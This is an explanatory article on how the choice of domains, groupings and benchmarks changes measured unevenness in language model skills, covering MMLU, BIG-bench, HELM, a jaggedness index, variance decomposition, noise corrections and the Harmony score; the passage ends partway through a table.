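# How the choice of domains and benchmarks changes the measured unevenness of AI skills

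## What it means to measure uneven skill across domains

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are better at some things than at others, often in ways that are strange by human standards. A model may outscore nearly every contestant in a mathematics competition and still do worse than most people at visual puzzles. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. To measure it, they give a model test questions, sort the questions into areas of skill, score each area, and calculate how far apart the scores are. Because people choose how to sort the questions, the same answers from the same model could look more or less uneven depending on who sorts them.

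The same model's skills can look more or less uneven depending on how broadly the domains are defined. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its accuracy ranged from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy, a gap of 43 percentage points. They also sorted the subjects into four broad groups, across which GPT-3's accuracy ranged only from 36.7% to 50.4%, a gap of less than 14 points.

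### Items, domains and profiles

An *item* is one scored test question or task. A *benchmark* is a set of items with a scoring rule. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. A *benchmark suite* is a set of benchmarks whose results people report together or combine. The line between a benchmark and a suite is loose in practice. For example, most people who cite MMLU, the test built by Hendrycks and colleagues, treat it as one benchmark, though it can also be seen as a collection of 57 small ones.

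A *domain* is a group of items or benchmarks that someone treats as one area of skill, such as law or reasoning. A *domain taxonomy* is the scheme that assigns items to domains. A model's *capability profile* is its list of scores, one for each domain, and the *spread* of the profile is how far those scores lie from one another. The simplest measure of spread is the range, the highest score minus the lowest. The standard deviation uses every score and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. GPT-3's four group scores on MMLU were 40.8, 50.4, 36.7 and 48.8, which gives a range of 13.7 points and a standard deviation of about 5.6.

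### How three suites drew their domains

MMLU sorts its subjects into humanities, social science, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "Other", a grouping somewhat like the faculties of a university. "Other" holds subjects that did not fit neatly elsewhere or that lacked thousands of free questions. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure how much a model had learned from its training text across subjects that people study, so students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam.

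The grouping of subjects is reasonable, but several could have been placed elsewhere, which would have changed the four group scores. Anatomy is in STEM, while clinical knowledge and medical genetics are in Other, along with accounting and marketing. Formal logic is in the humanities, as are law and prehistory. High school statistics is in STEM, but econometrics is in social science. Many subjects also combine a topic with a level of difficulty, and the order of difficulty for a model can differ from that for a student. GPT-3 scored 35.0% in college mathematics but 29.9% in elementary mathematics.

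BIG-bench, short for Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, was built to probe large language models and extrapolate what future ones would be able to do. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), anybody could submit a task, and reviewers judged submissions on ten criteria. The benchmark ended up with more than 200 tasks and no central taxonomy. Contributors tagged their own tasks with keywords such as "common sense" or "multilingual", often several per task, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Some of the dozens of keywords name a skill ("visual reasoning", "computer code"), while others describe the form of the task ("multi-step", "context length").

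When those keywords are treated as domains, one task's items can count toward several domain scores, whereas each MMLU subject belongs to only one group. The domains are also small, since most keywords had fewer than twenty tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* faced this problem when examining which kinds of task were "emergent", meaning that models scored near chance until they reached a certain size and then well above it. The keywords with the most emergent tasks were mostly the most common keywords overall. When ranked by the percentage of their tasks that were emergent, analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation and truthfulness were among the highest.

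BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used subset of BIG-bench, shows that a benchmark can be given a domain label after its tasks are chosen. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules used to narrow the collection to 23 tasks. They excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores for comparison, or a metric other than multiple choice or exact match. They also excluded every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. None of the rules mentions reasoning. Yet *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) describes BIG-bench and this subset as having served for years as the de facto tests of general reasoning, and it derives from the 23 tasks a list of eleven skills that a model would need, including temporal understanding, humour and arithmetic. When BIG-Bench Hard was new, a profile that used it as the "reasoning" score would have shown models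 trailing people at reasoning partly because the subset included only tasks on which models trailed people.

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tried to set out a taxonomy of what a full evaluation would include before choosing what to test, so that the gaps would be visible. Their benchmark, HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), was also meant to give every model the same tests. Before HELM, developers and researchers had tested the average model on just 17.9% of its core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common, so their profiles could not be compared.

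A scenario in HELM combines a task, a domain and a language, such as question answering on doctors' clinical notes in English. "Domain" here means the kind of text, which is narrower than an area of skill, and is broken down by genre, by who wrote the text or whom it concerns, and by when it dates from. Liang and colleagues found it hard to derive a list of tasks from first principles, so they started from the tracks of ACL 2022, a major conference on natural language processing. They matched each track to its typical tasks and kept those that ordinary users would meet directly. That left question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection, to which they added miscellaneous text classification. Nine of the 16 core scenarios are question answering. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that none of these units is natural and that "they can be made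 coarser and finer".

HELM's seven "targeted evaluations", which draw on 26 further scenarios, are closer to domains in the usual sense. They cover language, knowledge, reasoning, memorisation and copyright, disinformation, bias, and toxicity. Liang and colleagues added them to isolate particular skills and risks, so a single spread computed over all seven would mix things a model should do well with things it should not do at all.

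Evaluation schemes differ in how they select and group the same test material. HELM includes MMLU under question answering, but uses only a few of its 57 subjects. According to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), which describes a smaller version of the suite, both versions used five subjects to save effort: abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. MMLU classes three of these as STEM and two as social science, so its humanities and Other categories are left out. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) groups HELM Lite's material differently again. It counts NaturalQuestions, a set of Google search queries with answers from Wikipedia, as "science", and OpenbookQA, a set of questions about elementary science facts, as "general knowledge". A model that was good at school science but poor at trivia would get a low science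 score under that grouping.

All three suites are now outdated as tests of the strongest models. The best GPT-3 model averaged 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. By May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) listed GPT-4 at 86.4% in one set of results and 82.4% in another, not far below the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to stay hard for years now reach it in months. BIG-Bench Hard has a harder successor, and HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. MMLU has stayed in public use the longest. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*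 (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) still found it and two of its offshoots among the fifteen most popular benchmarks in developers' 2025 release announcements.

Researchers keep using benchmark categories after they stop using the tests themselves. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of questions in Urdu, keeps the headings STEM, Humanities, Social Sciences and Other. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) takes its categories from the official labels of MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, among others, to avoid imposing the researchers' own assumptions. Desai and colleagues used HELM's targeted evaluations to label the benchmarks they had drawn from it. Borrowing categories is sensible because it stops researchers from inventing domains to suit their results, but it also carries forward decisions that students working from free practice exams, volunteer task writers and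 conference organisers made for other purposes.

### The jaggedness index

Raw percentages are a poor basis for comparing domains, because 60% may be a good score on one test and a bad one on another. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, January 2026) proposes a measure that converts every score to a human scale before comparing domains. The measure requires a list of tasks, which may come from a framework of cognitive abilities, practical skills or effects in real use.

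For each task *i*, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ. The result, a z-score, is the number of human standard deviations by which the model sits above or below the average person. Then clip it, so that nothing goes above a ceiling *C* or below −*C*:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Z-scores are clipped at a ceiling, *C*, because models can be so far beyond people at some tasks that one enormous score would outweigh the rest. The paper suggests *C* = 3 as an example and acknowledges that any ceiling is somewhat arbitrary. It notes that *C* could be set at the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which is about 2.3 or 3.1 for a normal distribution.

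The *jaggedness index*, *J*, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all *N* tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

The unevenness score runs from 0 to *C*. A model scores 0 if it is above people by the same amount in every domain, or below them by the same amount in every domain. Because the formula squares the distances, unusually strong and unusually weak domains do not cancel out. A model that shares the average person's strengths and weaknesses counts as even, however much its raw scores vary.

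Morris and colleagues did the calculation for two Google models on two tests. AIME 2025 is an invitational mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual reasoning puzzles.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
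| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the puzzle score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. Neither is clipped, because both are below the ceiling of 3. Their mean is 0.49. With only two tasks, the index *J* is half the gap between the scores, which is about 1.50 here. Gemini 3 Pro's scores of 2.29 and 0.47 have a mean of 1.38 and an index of 0.91. The newer model is better at both tests and its skills are more even, mostly because its puzzle score rose by about 1.5 human standard deviations while its mathematics score rose by 0.3.

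The paper presents this as an illustration of the method. It does not endorse the two benchmarks, and it leaves the measurement of particular models to later research. The fall from 1.50 to 0.91 therefore applies to two tests and is weak evidence that Gemini's skills became more even in general. The result also depends on which tasks go into the sum and how finely they are split.

The two tests put some unevenness into the index. A perfect AIME paper, 15 out of 15, gives a z-score of 2.50, but a perfect ARC-AGI-1 result gives only 1.57 because the average person already does well at the puzzles. A model with full marks on both would therefore get an index of about 0.47, although it has no weakness that either test could detect. The human baselines also differ. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as experts and the puzzle baseline as people in general. If they had compared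 Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics with that of ordinary adults, its z-score would very likely have been higher, and a z-score at the ceiling of 3 would have made the index 2.01.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes another human scale, the percentage of people in a sample whom the system outperforms, across ten cognitive faculties. If human scores follow a normal distribution, Gemini 2.5 Pro's two results are about 82 percentage points apart on that scale and Gemini 3 Pro's are about 31 points apart. Between the two models, the gap shrinks by more than 60%, while the jaggedness index shrinks by 40%. The score scale, contamination (a model having seen test questions during training) and prompting effort all affect spread, whatever the domains are. For example, Liang and colleagues got scores of 79.1% and 30.2% from one model, OPT-175B, on the commonsense test HellaSwag by presenting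 the same answer choices in two different ways.

### Spread within a model and rank between models

Spread is how much one model's scores differ from domain to domain. Much of the evidence about domains is instead about whether the same models score highest in each. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to be about whether skills go together. Four of the models in *UrduMMLU* show how much the two can differ. The figures are accuracy in percent, with the gap in percentage points.

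| Model | STEM | Humanities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 97.09 | 74.57 | 22.52 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 96.15 | 57.98 | 38.17 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B-IT | 87.19 | 57.87 | 29.32 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 57.25 | 43.17 | 14.08 |

Every model scores much higher in STEM than in Humanities, by 14 to 38 points. A rank correlation doesn't measure this gap because it compares only the order of the models, which is the same in both columns. The correlation would be a perfect 1, which on its own could make STEM and Humanities look like one skill. Models can also swap places when their profiles are almost flat, as when one scores 80 and 81 in two domains and another scores 81 and 80.

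The weakest of the four models has the smallest gap. MMLU's early results showed the same pattern. GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than GPT-3, scored between 30.2% and 33.3% in all four subject groups, where guessing would have given 25%. A model that is weak in every domain has similar scores across them, so a small spread is not evidence of quality.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) finds a similar pattern for current systems on a very different set of domains. It estimates eight cognitive dimensions for each of several AI systems, and the systems share broadly the same strengths and weaknesses but differ in overall level. Semantic memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest dimensions, and action planning and object permanence were among the weakest. When profiles are parallel like this, the systems'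 rankings hardly change from one domain to the next, even though each system is uneven.

Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and state that all four of their main analyses compare model rankings rather than scores. If benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge" rank the models alike, that is a reason to doubt that the labels separate two skills. Similar rankings would not show how uneven any one model's skills are.

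## How grouping and selection change a spread by arithmetic alone

The spread of a model's profile can change even when all its answers stay the same. Suppose a test has 200 questions on law and 200 on chemistry. In each subject, half the questions require recall and half require calculation, such as working out the shares of an estate in law. A model gets 90% of the recall questions and 50% of the calculation questions right in both subjects. Sorting the questions by subject gives a flat profile, with 70% in both law and chemistry. Sorting them by skill gives 90% for recall and 50% for calculation, which is a standard deviation of 20 points.

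Both profiles are correct. Someone deciding whether to use the model for law or chemistry can learn from the subject profile that the model is equally accurate in both, but would still want to see the skill profile before trusting the model to divide an estate.

### Regrouping the same answers

The law of total variance explains how this happens. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. When people sort a set of scores into groups, the variance of the whole set equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the group averages, provided that each group counts in proportion to its size. For a test with domains *k*, this gives:

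Var(s) = Σ wₖ·σₖ² + Σ wₖ·(mₖ − m)²

Here *s* is an item's score, *wₖ* is the share of all items in domain *k*, *σₖ²* is the variance of item scores inside that domain, *mₖ* is the domain's score, and *m* is the overall score. The first sum is the within-domain variance and the second is the between-domain variance. The left-hand side depends only on the answers, so regrouping the items can only move variance from one sum to the other. The item-weighted spread of the profile is the square root of the between-domain variance.

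The table applies the law to the four kinds of question, treating the score on each kind as one observation. Every score is 20 points from the average of 70, so the total variance is always 400.

| Domains | Domain scores | Variance within | Variance between | Standard deviation of profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law; chemistry | 70, 70 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall; calculation | 90, 50 | 0 | 400 | 20 |
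| Law recall with chemistry calculation; chemistry recall with law calculation | 70, 70 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| All four kinds separately | 90, 90, 50, 50 | 0 | 400 | 20 |

Individual answers vary more than these averages because each answer is either right or wrong. If a share *m* of the answers is right, their variance is *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the whole test. When the examiner sorts by skill, this total splits into a within-domain part of 0.17, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, and a between-domain part of 0.2², or 0.04. The 40-point gap between recall and calculation therefore accounts for only 19% of the variance in the answers.

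Real groupings differ greatly in how much variance they capture. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, examined two benchmarks whose items come from shared sources. GSM-Symbolic contains school mathematics problems, with many variants of each template, and the template accounted for about three quarters of the variance in a small model's success. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and the repository accounted for only 3.4% of the variance for the median AI system. For a system that solves 70% of tasks, the variance in success is 0.21, and even this small share of it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between repositories. Much of this spread arose because some repositories had harder tasks, since the median share fell to 1.2% once Qiu allowed for difficulty.

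In the invented test, the model gets the same score in law and chemistry only because each subject has the same mix of recall and calculation questions. If law had 160 recall questions and 40 calculations, and chemistry had 40 and 160, the model would score 82% in law and 58% in chemistry, even though it would still be no better at law than at chemistry on either kind of question. A gap between subjects can therefore come entirely from the mix of questions the test's makers wrote for each.

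### Merging and splitting domains

Merging two domains cannot raise the item-weighted between-domain variance. *Spatial Decomposition of Inequality* (Shorrocks and Wan, 2004) shows a general form of this result for income inequality between regions. Combining two regions never raises the inequality between regions, for any measure of inequality that meets five conditions. One condition is that inequality falls when a richer person gives some income to a poorer one and the average stays the same. Merging two regions has the same effect on the calculation as replacing each region's average income with their combined average. Variance divided by the square of the mean meets the conditions, and merging doesn't change the overall mean, so the result also holds for variance.

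For variance, the size of the fall is easy to state. If the two domains hold shares *w*₁ and *w*₂ of the items and score *m*₁ and *m*₂, merging them lowers the between-domain variance by

[w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂)] · (m₁ − m₂)²

This is never negative, and it is zero only when the two domains have the same score. The rule applies only when one taxonomy is a coarser version of the other, so a taxonomy with fewer domains can still have a larger spread. For example, recall and calculation as two separate domains have a standard deviation of 20, while four domains that each mixed them equally would all score 70 and have a standard deviation of 0.

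The rule also fails when every domain counts equally, whatever its size. Three domains of equal size that score 92, 88 and 50 have a standard deviation of 18.93. Merging the two strong ones changes the profile to 90 and 50, and the unweighted standard deviation rises to 20 because the weak domain now makes up half of the profile instead of a third. If domains are weighted by their number of items, the merged domain counts twice as much as the weak one, and the standard deviation falls slightly to 18.86.

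The jaggedness index counts every task equally, so dividing one task into several can change it. In the two-task example from Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had z-scores of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual puzzles, and an index of 1.50. Suppose someone divides mathematics into algebra, geometry and number theory, and the model scores 1.99 in all three. The index falls to 1.30, even though the visual puzzles score is unchanged. Entering the same mathematics test three times would have the same effect.

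When a profile has only two different values, a distance *g* apart, its standard deviation is

g · √(p(1 − p))

where *p* is the share of domains that have the higher value. The result is largest when *p* is one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores are 3.01 apart, so with three strong domains out of four the index is 3.01 × √(0.75 × 0.25) = 1.30. With nine mathematics domains and one of puzzles it would be 0.90, about the same as the 0.91 that the two-task example gives for the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Splitting can also raise the index. If someone started from the four-domain profile and split the puzzles into three equal parts, there would be three domains on each side and the index would return to 1.50.

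These figures depend on the new domains having equal scores, which real domains rarely have. Any differences among the scores for the three parts of mathematics would add to the spread, and a standard deviation of about 0.87 among those scores would bring the index back to 1.50.

People who do well in algebra do not always do well in geometry, so human scores vary more on one part of an exam, relative to its length, than on the whole exam. If the three parts were equally long and equally hard, and human scores on any two of them had a correlation of 0.5, a model that was equally far ahead of the average person in each part would have a z-score of 1.62 in each instead of 1.99. The index would then be 1.14. Splitting an exam can therefore shrink a model's measured lead over people even when all the answers stay the same.

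Merging two domains can never widen the range between the highest and lowest scores, because the merged domain's score lies between the scores of its two parts. For the same reason, splitting a domain can never narrow the range. GPT-3 was therefore certain to have a narrower range across MMLU's four groups than across its 57 subjects, as long as each group's score was an average of its subjects' scores, though arithmetic alone doesn't determine how much narrower.

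Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues (2005), in *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, were concerned that economists dismissed gaps between ethnic groups because those gaps made up only a small share of total inequality. Inequality between groups can equal total inequality only if everyone within each group has the same income, or if every household is its own group. They therefore proposed dividing the inequality between groups by the maximum possible given the number and sizes of the groups.

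In the 400-question test, two domains of 200 questions cannot account for all the variance of 0.21. The most uneven way to sort 280 right answers is to fill one domain with them, which gives scores of 100% and 40% and a between-domain variance of 0.09. The skill grouping's between-domain variance of 0.04 is 19% of the total variance but 44% of this maximum. If the examiner then splits both skills by subject, the between-domain variance stays at 0.04, but the maximum for four domains rises to 0.17, with scores of 100%, 100%, 80% and 0%, so the share of the maximum falls to 24%. This share falls when someone adds a distinction that makes no difference to the scores, while the between-domain variance stays the same. Using the share makes taxonomies of different sizes easier to compare, but the maximum can require scores of 0% in one domain and 100% in another, which is hardly realistic.

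### Adding a domain

Adding a domain can reverse a trend between two generations of a model. The two-task index fell by about 0.60 between the two Gemini models. Morris and colleagues take this to mean that Gemini's skills are becoming more even.

Now give both models a hypothetical third task on which each is 2 human standard deviations below average.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Hypothetical task | Index with two tasks | Index with three tasks |
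|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | −2 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | −2 | 0.91 | 1.76 |

Adding the third task turns the 0.60 fall in spread into a rise of about 0.06, though each trend is correct for its own list of tasks. With two tasks, the newer model looks more even because its weaker skill has caught up with its stronger one. The third skill has not improved at all, so the other two have moved further from it.

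Only some third tasks would reverse the trend. If both models have the same score on the added task, the trend turns positive only when that score is below about −1.47. If both matched the average person, the index would still fall by 0.26, from 1.25 to 0.99. For the trend to reverse, both models have to be very weak at the added task, and the newer model must not have improved at it much. If Gemini 3 Pro scored −1.5 on the hypothetical task and the older model scored −2, Gemini 3 Pro's index would be about 1.55 and the trend would again be downward.

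### Choosing which domains to show

Leaving domains out can change the spread even more. Suppose a model's scores in ten domains are 95, 92, 90, 88, 85, 80, 70, 60, 45 and 30.

| Domains shown | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 73.5 | 20.9 | 65 |
| The five best | 90.0 | 3.4 | 10 |
| The three best and the three worst | 68.7 | 25.2 | 65 |

A developer who shows only the five best domains makes the model look better and more even, while a critic who shows the three best and three worst makes it look more uneven than the full profile does. Both can do this without misreporting any score. There are 252 ways to choose five of these ten domains, and the standard deviation of the chosen scores ranges from 3.4 for the five best to 27.3 for the three best and two worst.

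Selection has this effect because the choice of domains depends on their scores. If five of the ten domains were picked at random, the variance would average 388 over all possible picks, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 19.7. That is slightly below the full profile's 20.9 because the formula that divides by the number of domains gives lower values for small samples. A random pick of five can still be far from typical, but it does not tend to flatter the model. The range, however, can only narrow or stay the same when domains are left out.

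Selection need not be deliberate to have this effect. If someone drops every domain on which the model scores below 80 because they consider its tests unreliable or too hard, six scores remain, with a standard deviation of 4.9. Developers also choose which benchmarks to show when they release a model, so readers can learn little about the model from the spread across those benchmarks unless they know how the developer chose them.

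### Chance differences in small domains

Even a model with perfectly even skills will get uneven scores, because each domain has a limited number of questions. Suppose a model's true skill is 80% in each of 57 domains, as many as MMLU has subjects, and each domain has 100 questions. The scores will differ for the same reason that 100 tosses of a coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation. For *n* questions marked right or wrong, with a share *m* right, it is

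SE = √(m(1 − m) / n)

If a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and each of 57 domains has 100 questions, chance alone would give the domain scores a standard deviation of about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The best and worst domains would be about 18 points apart, although the model is equally good at all of them.

The gap is that wide because the range tends to grow with the number of domains. Each extra domain may have an unusually high or low score, and adding one can never narrow the range. For normally distributed values, *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) gives formulas for the average range, which grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of values. The average range is 1.13 standard deviations for two values, 3.08 for ten and 4.60 for 57. With a standard error of 4 points, those ranges are about 5, 12 and 18 points.

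Scores for larger domains are also less noisy. If someone merged the 57 domains into four of 1,425 questions each, the standard error would fall to about 1.1 points and the average range would fall from 18 points to about 2. The 5,700 answers would be the same, and there would be no real unevenness in either case.

The names of the domains play no part in this spread. If someone shuffled all 5,700 answers and dealt them into 57 piles, the piles' average scores would also have a standard deviation of about 4 points. When *N* answers are sorted at random into *K* piles, the between-pile variance is on average (*K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) of the total variance. Shorrocks and Wan argue more generally that the expected inequality between groups rises with the number of groups, because the groups get smaller and the averages of small groups vary more. They do not give a full proof, but the formula confirms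 it for variance when the sorting is random. Producing more spread than a random sort is an easy test for a taxonomy to pass. Elbers and colleagues considered using such a test for income and found that real groupings almost always passed it.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that noise inflates spread in general. They studied how much a model's accuracy differs between groups of people, such as age groups, but the mathematics is the same for groups of questions. In their simulations, they divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups. All six disparity measures they tested, including the range and the variance, were too high on average, and the excess grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. A taxonomy that includes a few very small domains can have more noise than one with many large domains.

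For the variance they give an exact expression. The measured variance between groups is on average the true variance plus the average squared standard error. The correction is to subtract an estimate of that noise:

estimated true variance = V − (1/K) · Σ SEₖ²

*V* is the measured variance of the *K* domain scores, calculated by dividing by *K* − 1. The jaggedness index divides by the number of tasks instead, so its square has to be multiplied by *K*/(*K* − 1) before the subtraction. In the example of 57 equal domains, the measured variance and the noise are both about 16, so the corrected variance is about zero. The correction matters most for profiles that are already fairly even. With an average score of 80%, it would lower a measured standard deviation of 10 points only to about 9.2, but it would lower one of 5 points to about 3.0.

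Chance also affects the corrected figure. When true skill is equal everywhere, the measured variance is sometimes below the expected noise, so subtracting the noise gives a negative result. Lum and colleagues replace negative results with zero. In the other runs, roughly half of the total, the result is positive, often equivalent to a standard deviation of one or two points. A small corrected spread can therefore appear even when true skill does not vary.

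Researchers often calculate error bars on the corrected spread with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the answers already collected and recalculates the result each time. This resampling adds noise to the noise already in the original answers. Lum and colleagues ran simulations with 100 equally sized groups whose true performance was equal. When they applied the ordinary correction to each new sample, intervals that should have contained the true variance 95% of the time never did. The intervals contained it 99.7% of the time when they subtracted both sources of noise.

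Claims about individual domains need more caution than claims about the overall spread. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, are generally too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly has an estimated standard error of zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get that score 36% of the time. Averaging the noise estimates over many domains evens out much of this error, but this doesn't help with a claim that one particular domain is the model's best or worst.

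Most of GPT-3's unevenness across MMLU subjects was probably real and not noise of this kind. If its true accuracy had been 43.9% in every subject, and each subject had only 100 questions, chance would have produced an average range of about 23 points. The measured range was 43 points, and MMLU averages 279 questions per subject, which would make the range from chance even smaller.

#### When the noise formula applies

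The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Miller applies the law of total variance to separate two sources of chance: which questions are on the test, and how the model happens to answer them. For example, a model that has an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly has a standard error of 4 points on 100 randomly chosen questions. So does a model that always answers 80% of possible questions correctly and always fails the rest. If both take the same test again, only the first model's scores will change.

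Repeating the test and averaging the results removes only the noise in a model's answers. The spread that remains is real for those questions but may not hold for others on the same subject. Someone who cares only about the exact tasks on the test, such as a firm that has listed every form it wants a model to fill in, should subtract only the noise in the answers. Measuring skill in law generally also requires subtracting the noise from the choice of questions.

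Questions that resemble one another make the noise larger than the formula predicts. If several questions concern the same passage, for example, a model that misreads the passage gets them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

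Qiu measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. A standard approximation multiplies the simple standard error by √(1 + (*V* − 1)ρ), where *V* is the number of items from each source and ρ measures how alike the results from one source are. With ten items per source and Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the multiplier is 2.77. If the 57 domains of equal skill each used ten such templates, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 11 points instead of 4. With a ρ of 0.037, Qiu's estimate for the software repositories, it would be about 4.6.

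## Experiments that regroup the same test answers

In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues tested two models on MMLU whose scores varied more across the 57 subjects than across the four broad groups. They called GPT-3's performance "lopsided" based on its subject scores, which ranged about three times as widely as its group scores. UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on question answering, had group scores between 40.2% and 56.6%, but it got 82.5% in marketing, its best subject. That is 28 points above its score for "Other", the group that contains marketing.

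Neither grouping matches the pattern that Hendrycks and colleagues noticed. Nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects were STEM subjects that depend on mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 learned facts more readily than procedures. For example, it could spell out the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, but it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. A separate calculation group would probably have scored below the 36.7% for STEM, which also includes anatomy and biology. GPT-3 also did especially badly in professional law and moral scenarios, which MMLU places in the humanities.

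Regrouping takes little computation because the model doesn't have to be run again. The prompts, the marking and any leaked questions stay the same, so only the new groups can change the spread. But regrouping can't reveal a weakness in a skill that no question tests. A wider spread also doesn't show that the new groups are better, since splitting groups can widen the range by arithmetic alone. To find out whether a group corresponds to a real skill, researchers have to check whether a model's score in that group predicts how it does on other questions.

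### Harmony: groups based on a model's predictions

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) groups questions by how similarly a model treats them, without using subject labels. It then calculates Harmony, a score from 0 to 1 for how evenly the model performs across the groups. The paper recommends reporting Harmony alongside accuracy, because a model that is strong in only one topic can look broadly capable on a test dominated by that topic.

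The method starts with the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each question, the researchers average these probabilities over the positions in the correct answer. If *p* and *q* are the averages for two questions, the similarity of the questions is

S = exp(−(τ/2) · [D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)])

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as two distributions become easier to tell apart, and τ is a scaling factor. The similarity is 1 when the two distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as *D* grows. This measure does not depend on whether the model answered correctly, unlike methods that build groups from a model's errors.

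A clustering algorithm then groups similar questions. The researchers try every number of groups from 2 to 20 and keep the number with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer questions are to their own group than to the nearest other group.

Harmony is calculated from the sizes and scores of these groups. For each group *k*, *wₖ* is its share of the questions, *mₖ* is the model's accuracy in it, and *m* is the overall accuracy. With *K* groups, the steps are:

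cₖ = exp(−((mₖ − m) / b)²)

pₖ = wₖcₖ / Σ wⱼcⱼ

H = −(1 / log K) · Σ pₖ · log pₖ

The first line gives each group a closeness value, which is 1 if the group's accuracy equals the overall accuracy and falls quickly as the two diverge. The second multiplies each group's closeness by its size and rescales the results into shares that add up to 1. The third defines harmony as the entropy of those shares divided by its maximum, so harmony is highest when all the shares are equal. The width *b* determines how quickly closeness falls. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the group accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

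### What the Harmony score measures

Harmony depends on both how balanced the test is and how evenly the model performs across groups. The table applies the formula to four simple, invented profiles to show how far harmony can differ from the spread in scores. The standard deviations are in percentage points and weight each group by its number of questions.

| Share of questions in each group | Accuracy in each group (%) | Standard deviation | Harmony |
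|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 70, 70 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 50%, 50% | 90, 50 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Five groups of 20% | 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 | 14.1 | 0.87 |
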